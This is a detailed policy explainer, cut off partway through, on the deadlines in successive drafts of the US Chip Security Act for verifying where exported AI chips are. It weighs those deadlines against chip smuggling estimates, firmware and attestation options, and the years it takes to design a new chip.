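# Deadlines in US Law for Location Verification on AI Chips, and the Time It Takes to Design a Chip

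## Why does the United States want to know where its AI chips are?

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress (H.R. 3447 in the House, S. 1705 in the Senate), would require some means of detecting the diversion of exported AI chips, which is their movement to a place or user that their export authorization does not allow. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025, and a bipartisan House group followed within days in response to reports of smuggling into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The first version gave the government 180 days from enactment to impose the requirement. The March 2026 text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives it a year. By early December 2026, negotiators were adding the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual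 defense bill.

A law can set a date months away. A change to the silicon of a chip takes years.

### Which chips need a license

An AI accelerator is a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia dominates the market. Its H100 is the usual yardstick, and its later Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300. AMD sells competing chips. The US controls target these data-center parts and leave alone the standard graphics cards in gaming PCs, as Mulligan (2025) explains in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

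The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations, decides on license applications and investigates violations. In October 2022 it began to require licenses for advanced chips bound for China, and a year later it tightened the rules. The control list covers the chips under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also lists related ".z" entries, which cover products that reach the same performance but that BIS classifies elsewhere, for instance because of their encryption.

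Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip and its destination. Sales to China need one, and the chance of getting it depends on the chip's performance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for case-by-case review, subject to conditions. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to US customers. Faster chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell, face a presumption of denial.

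The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, added a license requirement for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers diversion from those countries unusually likely. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.

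### How a seller loses sight of a chip

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, but many more go through intermediaries. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) trace these routes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Companies such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE buy chips and build them into servers. Some of those servers go to a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely deal with end customers. They supply many resellers, which are mostly small and scattered around the world.

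Each sale adds a party whom the chip designer has never met, and the law gives the designer only limited reason to investigate. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the goods unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them. Under BIS guidance, exporters must ask questions when a transaction raises a red flag, and they may not deliberately avoid learning the answer. The foreign reseller is also liable, because US export law still applies to the goods abroad. But to prove a case against a small trading company abroad, investigators need its records and perhaps a visit to its premises, and they usually depend on the local government for both.

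BIS itself knows little more. The license applications and export filings it holds record what companies have shipped over time, but they do not show what is in a particular building today, and the general recordkeeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. An inspector can therefore arrive at a data center without a reliable list of what should be there. Avellar and Grunewald note that the bureau is also short of money and works with old technology. They think a gap would remain even if Congress gave it the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Mulligan in 2025 that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the initial export.

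### How many chips reach China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most thorough public estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The median estimate through the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, counting each chip by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and about as much as the US company xAI had at the time.

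Epoch AI based the number on two estimates, one from exports and one from sales in China. For the first, it added up the publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that sum for allegations that may prove false, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. No one has measured what share of smuggling is detected, so Epoch assumed a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, informed by how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of gray-market sellers that journalists had found by a plausible volume for each, and added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000. The published estimate blends thousands of simulated draws from the two.

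Two of the alleged cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 total. In one, US prosecutors allege that people at the server builder Super Micro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If all of Megaspeed's chips are accounted for, the total falls to about 170,000. Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed starts at zero to allow for that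 possibility.

Other estimates are in the same range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS model to 2025 and got a running total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's count of Chinese sellers also draws on CNAS, so agreement among the three is weak confirmation.

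Customs data offer a separate check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Trade records can differ for innocent reasons, but false export declarations would produce a gap of this size. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips that documents name explicitly, which gives a very low minimum estimate. It found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total.

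The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is large enough to matter for policy. If the true amount is near the bottom of the range, smuggling is a secondary source of chips for China, and the authorities already know about most of it. If it is near the top, smugglers have brought in more computing power than China has made or legally bought.

Chinese companies also get around the controls by renting restricted chips in data centers abroad, which was generally legal before the November rule. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Location checks would not stop the renting, because a rented chip in Malaysia is in the location listed in its paperwork. BIS has tried to address renting by requiring licenses for data centers that serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

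### What can change after a chip leaves the factory

In late 2025 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, shipped a system with 72 Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia. About a year later Bloomberg reported that the system was in a data center in Shanghai. Its reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents, and Gigabyte matched them to its sales records, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The company said it did not know how the system got there. It had required the buyer to promise in writing not to divert the hardware.

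The chip began as a design at Nvidia, and a contract manufacturer made it. Until the design goes to the factory, engineers can add any circuit they want, such as a tamper sensor or a lock that stops the chip from working without a fresh license code. The factory builds the circuits into the chip layer by layer, so nobody can add one to a finished chip. A new circuit requires a new version of the chip, and the millions of chips already in use would still lack it.

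One feature of the silicon matters especially here. Each advanced AI chip contains its own secret cryptographic key, and with it the chip can perform device attestation, a signed statement of its identity and of the code it is running. (A company's written attestation about its chips is a different thing, and the bill provides for those too.) It works as an exchange:

- A trusted computer sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
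- The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded, combines this with the random number and signs the result with its secret key.
- The trusted computer checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has certified as belonging to a genuine chip.

A valid signature shows that this particular chip answered just now, since a recording of an old answer would contain the wrong number. A serial-number sticker can't show this, because anyone can move it to another box. The signature alone does not reveal where the chip is, so the proposals infer its location by timing the signed reply, which cannot arrive sooner than a signal can travel from the chip.

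All this depends on the key staying secret. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is tiny and hard to extract. Someone with very specialized tools might still extract it. The existing key may also not be enough for location checks. Avellar and Grunewald base these checks on the attestation chips can already perform, but their list of steps has manufacturers giving each chip a secret key and storing it securely, which suggests that part of that work remains to be done.

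The Blackwell parts went from the chip factory to Gigabyte for assembly into a server. The silicon was final by this stage, but the firmware could still change. Firmware is low-level code that runs on small controllers inside the chip. It starts the chip, manages its power and handles its security functions. The chipmaker writes it and can issue new versions for years after the sale. A server builder can load the current version before shipping, and a data-center operator can install a later one. The bill's early dates depend mostly on firmware. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, thought that Nvidia could add location checks with an update, since the chips already have the hardware to communicate.

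The server then traveled to Malaysia in a crate, without power. While a chip has no power, no one can update it and it cannot respond to a signal. Avellar and Grunewald consider this a limit of any check that relies on the chip's responses, because if someone diverts a server between the exporter's dock and the customer's building, the check cannot detect the diversion until someone plugs the server in and connects it to a network.

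The operator adds the last layer of software in the data center. It includes drivers, which let a server's operating system control its AI chips, and tools for managing thousands of chips at once. This software runs on the server's ordinary processors and is the easiest part to change. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a management tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several sites. It could also indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). But customers choose whether to run it, and an operator in Shanghai would presumably not run it on a server that is supposed to be in Malaysia.

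The same is partly true of firmware. Nvidia can sign an update so that no one else can alter it, but whoever has the machine controls the installation. An operator with something to hide can keep the old version, unless the chip or the software it needs gives them a reason to upgrade.

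## What have the bills required, and by what date?

The May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have required location verification on every exported AI chip within 180 days of enactment. The version from a year later would require a reliable way to detect diversion within one year, and periodic inspections would be one acceptable method. The newer deadline is far easier to meet, mostly because the bill requires less.

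### The bill of May 2025

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House bill, which an archived copy, AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), dates to May 15. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue a rule allowing covered chips to go abroad only if they were "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification".

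In that phrase, "outfitted with" suggests something in or on the product, and "implement location verification" means that it has to establish where the product is. The one-line definition of a chip security mechanism allowed software, firmware, hardware or physical security. It did not mention inspections or company attestations, and it is hard to see how a chip could be "outfitted with" an inspection.

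The bill limited Commerce to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, a condition that the later drafts kept. The bill therefore did not require anyone to design a new chip in 180 days. But it did not rule out a hardware mandate either, and a chipmaker in May 2025 could reasonably wonder what Commerce would consider feasible.

The same 180-day deadline applied to a reporting duty. Anyone with an export license for a covered chip would have to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that the chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with.

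Within a year of enactment, Commerce would also have to study additional mechanisms and report to Congress. The study would have to cover protection against tampering, "workload verification" (checking what computations a chip is running), and methods of changing how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally, including disabling it remotely. If Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within two years of finishing the study, so at most three years after enactment.

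### What changed during 2025

Two months later the sponsors had a much softer draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redline dated July 15, shows the edits. ("ANS" stands for an amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaces a bill's whole text.) The draft extended both the main deadline and the deadline for the reporting duty from 180 days to one year. It also loosened the requirement that exporters ship chips "outfitted with" a mechanism, so that the chips only had to be "secured by" one.

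That change of verb matters because of a list that the redline added to the definition. It gave four examples of an acceptable mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications by a company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for, as long as it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- "ping-based location verification", in which a trusted landmark server at a known place sends the chip a timed challenge;
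- any other mechanism that Commerce finds can verify the chip's location "with significant confidence".

Only the ping needs new code on or near the chip. The audit and the certification need people and records.

The redline also introduced most of the exclusions the bill has had since. Commerce would not have to mandate a hardware-based location mechanism, a kill switch or geofencing. Companies that manufacture chips would have duties only if they also designed them, which exempts a contract manufacturer such as TSMC and leaves Nvidia responsible. The redline excluded chips not marketed for AI data centers. It also removed references to workload verification and to changing how stolen chips work from the study of further mechanisms, leaving protection against tampering and a catch-all for "any other method".

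Under the draft, Commerce had to develop incentives for these enhanced mechanisms, such as faster license processing for chips that had them. But a later clause still required Commerce to mandate the mechanisms it found appropriate. The draft contained no explanation of how the incentives and the mandate fit together.

Huizenga then tried to attach the measure to that year's defense bill. His proposal of August 29, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), is labeled "Discussion Draft" and was unfinished. In one bracketed note, the drafters ask which record Commerce has to maintain. Another note gives the start date of an annual study as two question marks. The draft also allowed Commerce two years to complete its assessment of enhanced mechanisms but required a report on the results after one year, an error introduced in the July edits. Its substance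 was close to that of the July version, except that it now required only a mechanism that "permits" location verification. The measure did not become law that year.

### What changed in 2026

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text 42 to 0. In the passage that Rehman quotes from it, Commerce would require, "to the maximum extent practicable", a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. This replaces location verification as the goal.

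Verifying a chip's location is a stricter requirement than verifying that it has not gone to a destination of concern. To verify the location of a server in Malaysia, an exporter has to show that it is in Malaysia, or even in the right building. To meet the weaker requirement, the exporter only has to show that the server has not ended up in China or another listed country. A server moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission would fail the stricter test but could pass the weaker one.

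Huizenga proposed the measure again as an amendment to the 2027 defense bill, in drafts dated June 17 and June 28. The June 28 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is 24 pages long and gives the most detailed account of what the sponsors want. It keeps the March goal, but the requirement applies "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that Commerce makes earlier in the year, instead of "to the maximum extent practicable."

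Those recommendations would come from a study that Commerce would have to begin on the day of enactment, consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the public. The 2025 drafts had no such step before the main requirement. Commerce would identify possible mechanisms, estimate their costs, develop incentives for adopting them and recommend a set that is technically feasible, cost-effective and good for US technology leadership. It would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue the final rule within a year.

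| | May 2025 bill | July 15, 2025 redline | August 29, 2025 amendment | June 28, 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, with a report at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
| Core wording | Chips "outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement location verification" | Chips "secured by" mechanisms that "implement location verification" | Chips "secured by" a mechanism that "permits location verification" | Chips "secured by" a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of illegal diversion to a destination of concern |
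| Accepted mechanisms | Software, firmware, hardware or physical security, with no examples | The same, with audits, company certifications and pings as examples | As in July | Audits, company attestations, pings, and other mechanisms or combinations |
| Hardware for location checks | Not ruled out | No duty to mandate a "hardware-based" mechanism | As in July | No duty to mandate one that "requires physical changes to hardware" |
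| Waiver | None | Yes, with 7 days' notice to Congress | As in July | Yes, on different grounds and with 30 days' notice |
| Enhanced mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must require suitable ones within two more | Study within two years; Commerce must require suitable ones within two more | As in July | Study within two years, then yearly for three; Commerce may require suitable ones within two years of a study |

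The March text belongs between the last two columns. It had the same one-year deadline and nearly the same core wording as the June amendment.

### The clauses that decide what is feasible

The list of accepted mechanisms is the main reason the one-year date is realistic. If Commerce decided that audits and attestations were reliable enough, it could satisfy the June 28 amendment without any new firmware. It could also mix methods, because the amendment allows requirements to differ by region and by company. For example, Commerce might accept a yearly attestation from a large US cloud company for its data center in Britain, but require pings for chips that a small reseller has sold in Malaysia.

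The 2025 drafts all required the mechanism to be in place before a chip left the country. The March and June texts drop the word "before" from the main requirement, which allows methods that begin only after the chip has arrived, such as an audit at the customer's data center.

Attestations come with stricter conditions than they did in 2025. The company now has to keep secure control of repair and disposal as well as operation, which matters because a chip recorded as broken or scrapped is easy to lose. But the condition on repair applies only to repairs that the company does or directly supervises, so it may not cover a chip sent to an outside repair shop. The amendment also lets Commerce accept attestations from other companies that it finds reliable, but the conditions on control mention only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a trusted foreign company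 would have to prove.

Rehman, who writes as a layperson and not a lawyer, points out that the committee text describes audits as "periodic", which does not imply that they are random or come at short notice. The June 28 amendment uses the same word. An operator who knows the date of an audit can move the evidence beforehand. Commerce could require surprise visits in its rule, because any mechanism has to allow "reliable verification", but nothing obliges it to do so.

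Commerce may use only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the president signs the law, although the requirement takes effect up to a year later. If Nvidia got a new kind of location check working in August 2027, the check would be ready before the final rule, but Nvidia could argue that it was not feasible at enactment and that Commerce therefore cannot demand it at this stage.

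The strength of that argument would depend on the meaning of "feasible", a word the amendment's definitions do not cover. A technique might count as feasible once a laboratory has shown it on one type of chip, which would give Commerce a good deal of room to push companies. Or it might count only when every chipmaker could ship it to customers, in which case the slowest company would more or less set the standard.

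The 2025 drafts did not require Commerce to mandate a "hardware-based" location mechanism. That term was ambiguous. Even a firmware check has to sign its reply with the secret key in the chip, so a chipmaker could have argued that it was hardware-based. The June wording removes the ambiguity by making the test only whether the mechanism "requires physical changes to hardware". A firmware update that uses a key already in the chip does not require such changes.

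The clause covers only location verification. A sensor that detects when someone opens the chip's package would be new hardware, but its purpose would be to detect tampering, so Commerce could consider it later as an enhanced mechanism, as long as it did not hinder the chip's performance.

The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of the product. These include kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The scheme is therefore limited to detection. If a check reveals that a chip is probably in Shanghai, the chip keeps running while BIS investigates.

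These exclusions protect chipmakers less than they first seem to. They come under a heading about how to interpret the law, after the phrase "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to". Read literally, this wording means that the law does not order Commerce to mandate a kill switch or a hardware change, but it does not forbid Commerce from doing so under other powers. The amendment separately preserves the department's other enforcement authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control statute.

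Under the 2025 drafts, Commerce could waive the law's requirements only after using the Foreign Direct Product Rule against foreign AI chips. That rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. If large volumes of foreign chips still undermined the law's goals, Commerce could then issue the waiver after giving Congress a week's notice.

The June text lets Commerce waive any requirement only if it concludes, after consulting State, Defense and Energy, that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that Commerce's existing powers have not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. It must send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. Commerce could not waive a requirement just because Nvidia's firmware was late, and the amendment has no provision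 for an extension. The department could instead accept a different mechanism, such as audits, until the firmware was ready.

The amendment also has no fallback if Commerce is late. It gives the Secretary of Commerce one year to issue a rule, and until that rule exists, exporters are not required to install any mechanism.

### Which chips would the rule reach?

The June 28 amendment applies to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. Under US export law, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within the same country. The requirement doesn't cover chips that are already abroad when the rule takes effect and stay with their owners, which include most of the millions of chips that companies have already installed.

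Older chips would come under the rule if their owners resold them. For example, a server might have reached Malaysia in late 2025, as Gigabyte's did. If its owner sold it to another Malaysian company in 2028, the sale would be an in-country transfer, and the chips inside would need a security mechanism. Because the chips would be three years old by then, the mechanism would have to be an inspection, an attestation or whatever firmware they could still accept. Smuggling the same server to Shanghai would be a reexport, which the rule would also cover, but a smuggler would be unlikely to comply.

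Chips inside the United States are exempt, so someone could avoid the requirement by buying chips from an American seller and smuggling them out. If the mechanism is firmware, the smuggled chips might well have it anyway, because Nvidia could give all its customers the same version. Audits and attestations would not cover the smuggled chips.

The amendment covers products under the 3A090, 4A090 and ".z" entries on the control list, and anything substantially similar. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switch chips that mainly route traffic, and products not designed or marketed for data centers. Commerce would have to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only data-center products.

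A "destination of concern" is any country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. Malaysia is not under an embargo, so unless Commerce adds it, the mechanism would not need to detect a chip diverted from Singapore to Malaysia, even though the diversion would remain as illegal under the sponsors' text as it was before.

The reporting rule for failed checks also changed. The May 2025 bill required license holders to report credible information that something was wrong. The June amendment lets Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism "fail[s] to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A lack of response would then be enough to trigger a report. This is a much better rule for detecting smuggled chips, since a diverted chip is more likely to stop responding than to transmit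 its location. But Commerce can now choose whether to impose the reporting duty, which the 2025 bill made compulsory.

The amendment leaves open who must run the checks. It could be the chip designer, the server builder, the distributor or the data-center operator, and Commerce would have to seek public comment on which categories of people the requirement covers. Commerce would also have to explain how the rule works in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad or protect private data.

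Commerce would have separate power to keep a record of covered chips abroad, listing each one's location and current user. The May 2025 text would have let it demand this information only from license holders, but the June text would let it ask anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export or physical security. The power covers any chip that "has been exported" and sets no starting date, so the record could arguably include chips that left the country years ago. If Commerce kept such a record, BIS inspectors would have a list of the chips that should be in a building before they visited it, which they now lack.

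### The calendar if the law takes effect at the end of 2026

All the deadlines run from the date of enactment. If the president signed the defense bill on December 31, 2026, the deadlines would fall on the dates below. An earlier signature would make each deadline earlier by the same number of days.

| Latest date | June 28, 2026 amendment | May 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| June 29, 2027 (180 days) | Defense Department reports on AI use by China's rocket force | Commerce requires location verification on exports |
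| July 29, 2027 (210 days) | Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | – |
| September 27, 2027 (270 days) | Commerce proposes regulations | – |
| December 31, 2027 (one year) | Commerce issues the final rule and the requirement begins | Commerce finishes its study of additional mechanisms |
| December 31, 2028 (two years) | Commerce finishes its first study of enhanced mechanisms | Commerce begins yearly reviews of new mechanisms |
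| December 31, 2029 (three years) | Commerce finishes its second study | Last date for Commerce to require the additional mechanisms |
| December 31, 2030 (four years) | Last date for Commerce to require enhanced mechanisms from the first study | Third yearly review |

The main requirement comes 185 days later than in the original bill, but engineers would not get all of that time. Commerce could spend the first 210 days on its study. Companies would learn in late July 2027 which mechanisms it planned to propose, and the requirement would start 155 days later. Commerce would have 95 days between the draft regulations and the final rule to receive companies' comments and revise the draft. The final rule and the requirement have the same deadline, and the amendment provides no transition period between them.

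A chipmaker that waited for the July report before starting work would have less time than the 180 days from enactment that the May 2025 bill allowed. Companies can start earlier. The amendment names ping-based verification, and chipmakers have known since July 2025 that it was on the sponsors' list.

These dates are also the latest allowed, as Rehman notes in arguing that Commerce should move much faster than the law requires. The June amendment would let the department send its recommendations to Congress in March and issue the final rule in the summer.

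The timetable for enhanced mechanisms is much longer, and the outcome less certain. The May 2025 bill would have obliged Commerce to require suitable mechanisms by the end of 2029. The June amendment changes "shall" to "may", so Commerce could choose whether to require them, and moves the date to the end of 2030, assuming that Commerce takes the full two years over its first study. Commerce would repeat the study each year through 2031. It would have two years to act after it "completes the assessment", an ambiguous clause that could mean only the first study counts, or that each study opens a new two-year window, the last of which would close at the end of 2033.

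Either way, new chip hardware becomes relevant only at this stage. A company that began work on a tamper sensor when the first study came out, in December 2028, would have at most two years before Commerce could require it on exports, and no guarantee that Commerce ever would. To encourage this work, the amendment requires Commerce to develop incentives and to recommend any appropriate loosening of export controls for chips with enhanced mechanisms. It omits the faster license processing that the 2025 drafts offered.

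### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House passed its version of the defense bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That vote does not show whether the House adopted Huizenga's amendment, because the House Rules Committee had sent the bill to the floor under a structured rule, which let members vote only on amendments the committee had selected. The June 28 text is what the sponsors proposed, and the House, the Senate or the negotiators may have changed it.

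*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described reports in mid-July that three export-control bills, the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, would go into the Senate's defense bill. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to putting "negative content about China" in the bill. Three months later, the full Senate had still not passed it, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with one that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee.

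Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support for the chip bills on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee oversees export controls, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. It also reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures. As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final text, though Bloomberg expected it within days.

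Faisal's summary hints at what that text contains. It describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips abroad. The "or" suggests that the negotiators have kept the choice of mechanisms, although one phrase in a secondhand summary is weak evidence. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three bills, stated a stronger aim on December 3, saying that any chip that leaves the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June amendment would not guarantee that, because a company could comply with regular audits and no tag if Commerce agreed.

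The other two bills in the package do not require location checks. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. If legal sales stopped, buyers in China would have more reason to turn to smugglers, which would make detecting diversion more important.

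There are good reasons to expect the package to become law. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than 50 years. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65 percent. The story appeared on the morning of December 3, before Scott's hearing with Nvidia's chief executive that day, so the odds have probably improved since. But Faisal recalls that Nvidia got a related measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defense bill a year earlier with White House support.

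### Other proposals for location checks

The Trump administration took up location verification before Congress acted on it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore using it on advanced AI chips, to keep the chips out of countries of concern. The plan set no deadline and imposed no requirements on companies.

Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who backs the Chip Security Act, plans a separate bill that would require chips to have a license to operate. It would go much further than the measure in the defense bill, because a chip that stops working when its license runs out has something very close to a kill switch. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act have been careful since July 2025 not to mandate one.

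Without waiting for a law, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits.

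## How long does it take to put a new feature into an AI chip?

Fleet Intelligence is software, so Nvidia can ask customers to install it on servers they already own. Adding a new circuit requires a new chip, and for a large AI accelerator that takes about three years from the day someone requests the circuit.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also expect that significant design changes could take several years to reach production. Factories would keep making chips without the new feature in the meantime, so O'Gara and colleagues highly value methods that work on chips already in use.

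Even a small feature would take most of the three years, because it has to go through the same stages as the rest of the chip. This would be true, for example, of a tamper sensor that added its readings to the chip's signed replies, even though the sensor would take up only a tiny part of the silicon.

### From a request to a finished design

The first stage is architecture, in which senior engineers decide what the chip will do and how its parts will work together. For the tamper sensor, they would have to decide whether it works while the server has no power, where it stores its record, and how a repair shop can reset it without enabling smugglers to do the same.

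In logic design, engineers write code that describes what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. They reuse many blocks from earlier chips, but a new security feature may have no earlier version to copy.

Verification means looking for mistakes in that code before anyone makes the chip. Engineers run the design in simulators and on special-purpose machines that imitate it. They would check, for instance, what happens if the power fails while the sensor is writing its record, or whether another part of the chip can erase the record. This work begins during logic design and continues until tape-out, when the company sends the finished design to the factory. Verification takes up about half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, an industry survey with 604 participants. Most of their projects were behind schedule.

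In physical design, engineers turn the code into a map of transistors and wires. They have to fit everything in, keep the chip cool enough and make sure signals arrive on time. AI chips leave them little room. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, has two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the factory's equipment can print in one exposure, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. The limit is 858 square millimeters, so on a chip that already fills that area, a new block has to take space from something else.

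A small team can do all this much faster for a simple chip. Google's engineers designed, verified, built and deployed the company's first AI chip, the TPU, in 15 months, and they did not have to correct the first version. But that chip only ran trained models and used an older, easier manufacturing process. A company could not expect to develop a chip like Rubin as quickly.

### Why a late feature costs more than its own design time

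At the design freeze, the chip team stops accepting new features. Each company chooses its own date, usually late in logic design, when most of the code is written and the physical designers need a stable version. For a large AI chip, nine months before tape-out is a reasonable guess. Engineers continue to correct mistakes after the freeze.

Suppose a request for the tamper sensor arrived two months after the freeze, and a few engineers could write the circuit in six weeks. The verification team would have to repeat its tests on everything that shares power, memory or wiring with the sensor. The physical designers would have to make room for it, and moving one block can lengthen the wires to neighboring blocks so much that signals arrive too late, and then those blocks have to move too. Tape-out would slip for the whole chip, and the company might lose its place in the factory's schedule.

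That delay could be expensive. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin, the system that combines Rubin with Nvidia's Vera processor, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. A three-month delay to add a late feature would have postponed about that much in sales, although some customers would have bought Blackwell systems in the meantime.

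Late changes also cause errors. In an older industry survey that SemiWiki summarized, functional flaws were the most common reason for a respin, a corrected version of a chip made after tape-out. Some of those flaws came from changes in the specification, and others came from design errors or specifications that were wrong from the start. A regulator that changed its requirements after the freeze would be changing the specification.

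### From tape-out to volume production

The factory first makes a set of masks. A mask is a patterned plate that controls where light falls on a silicon wafer, the thin disk on which the factory builds many chips at once. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks because each layer has its own pattern.

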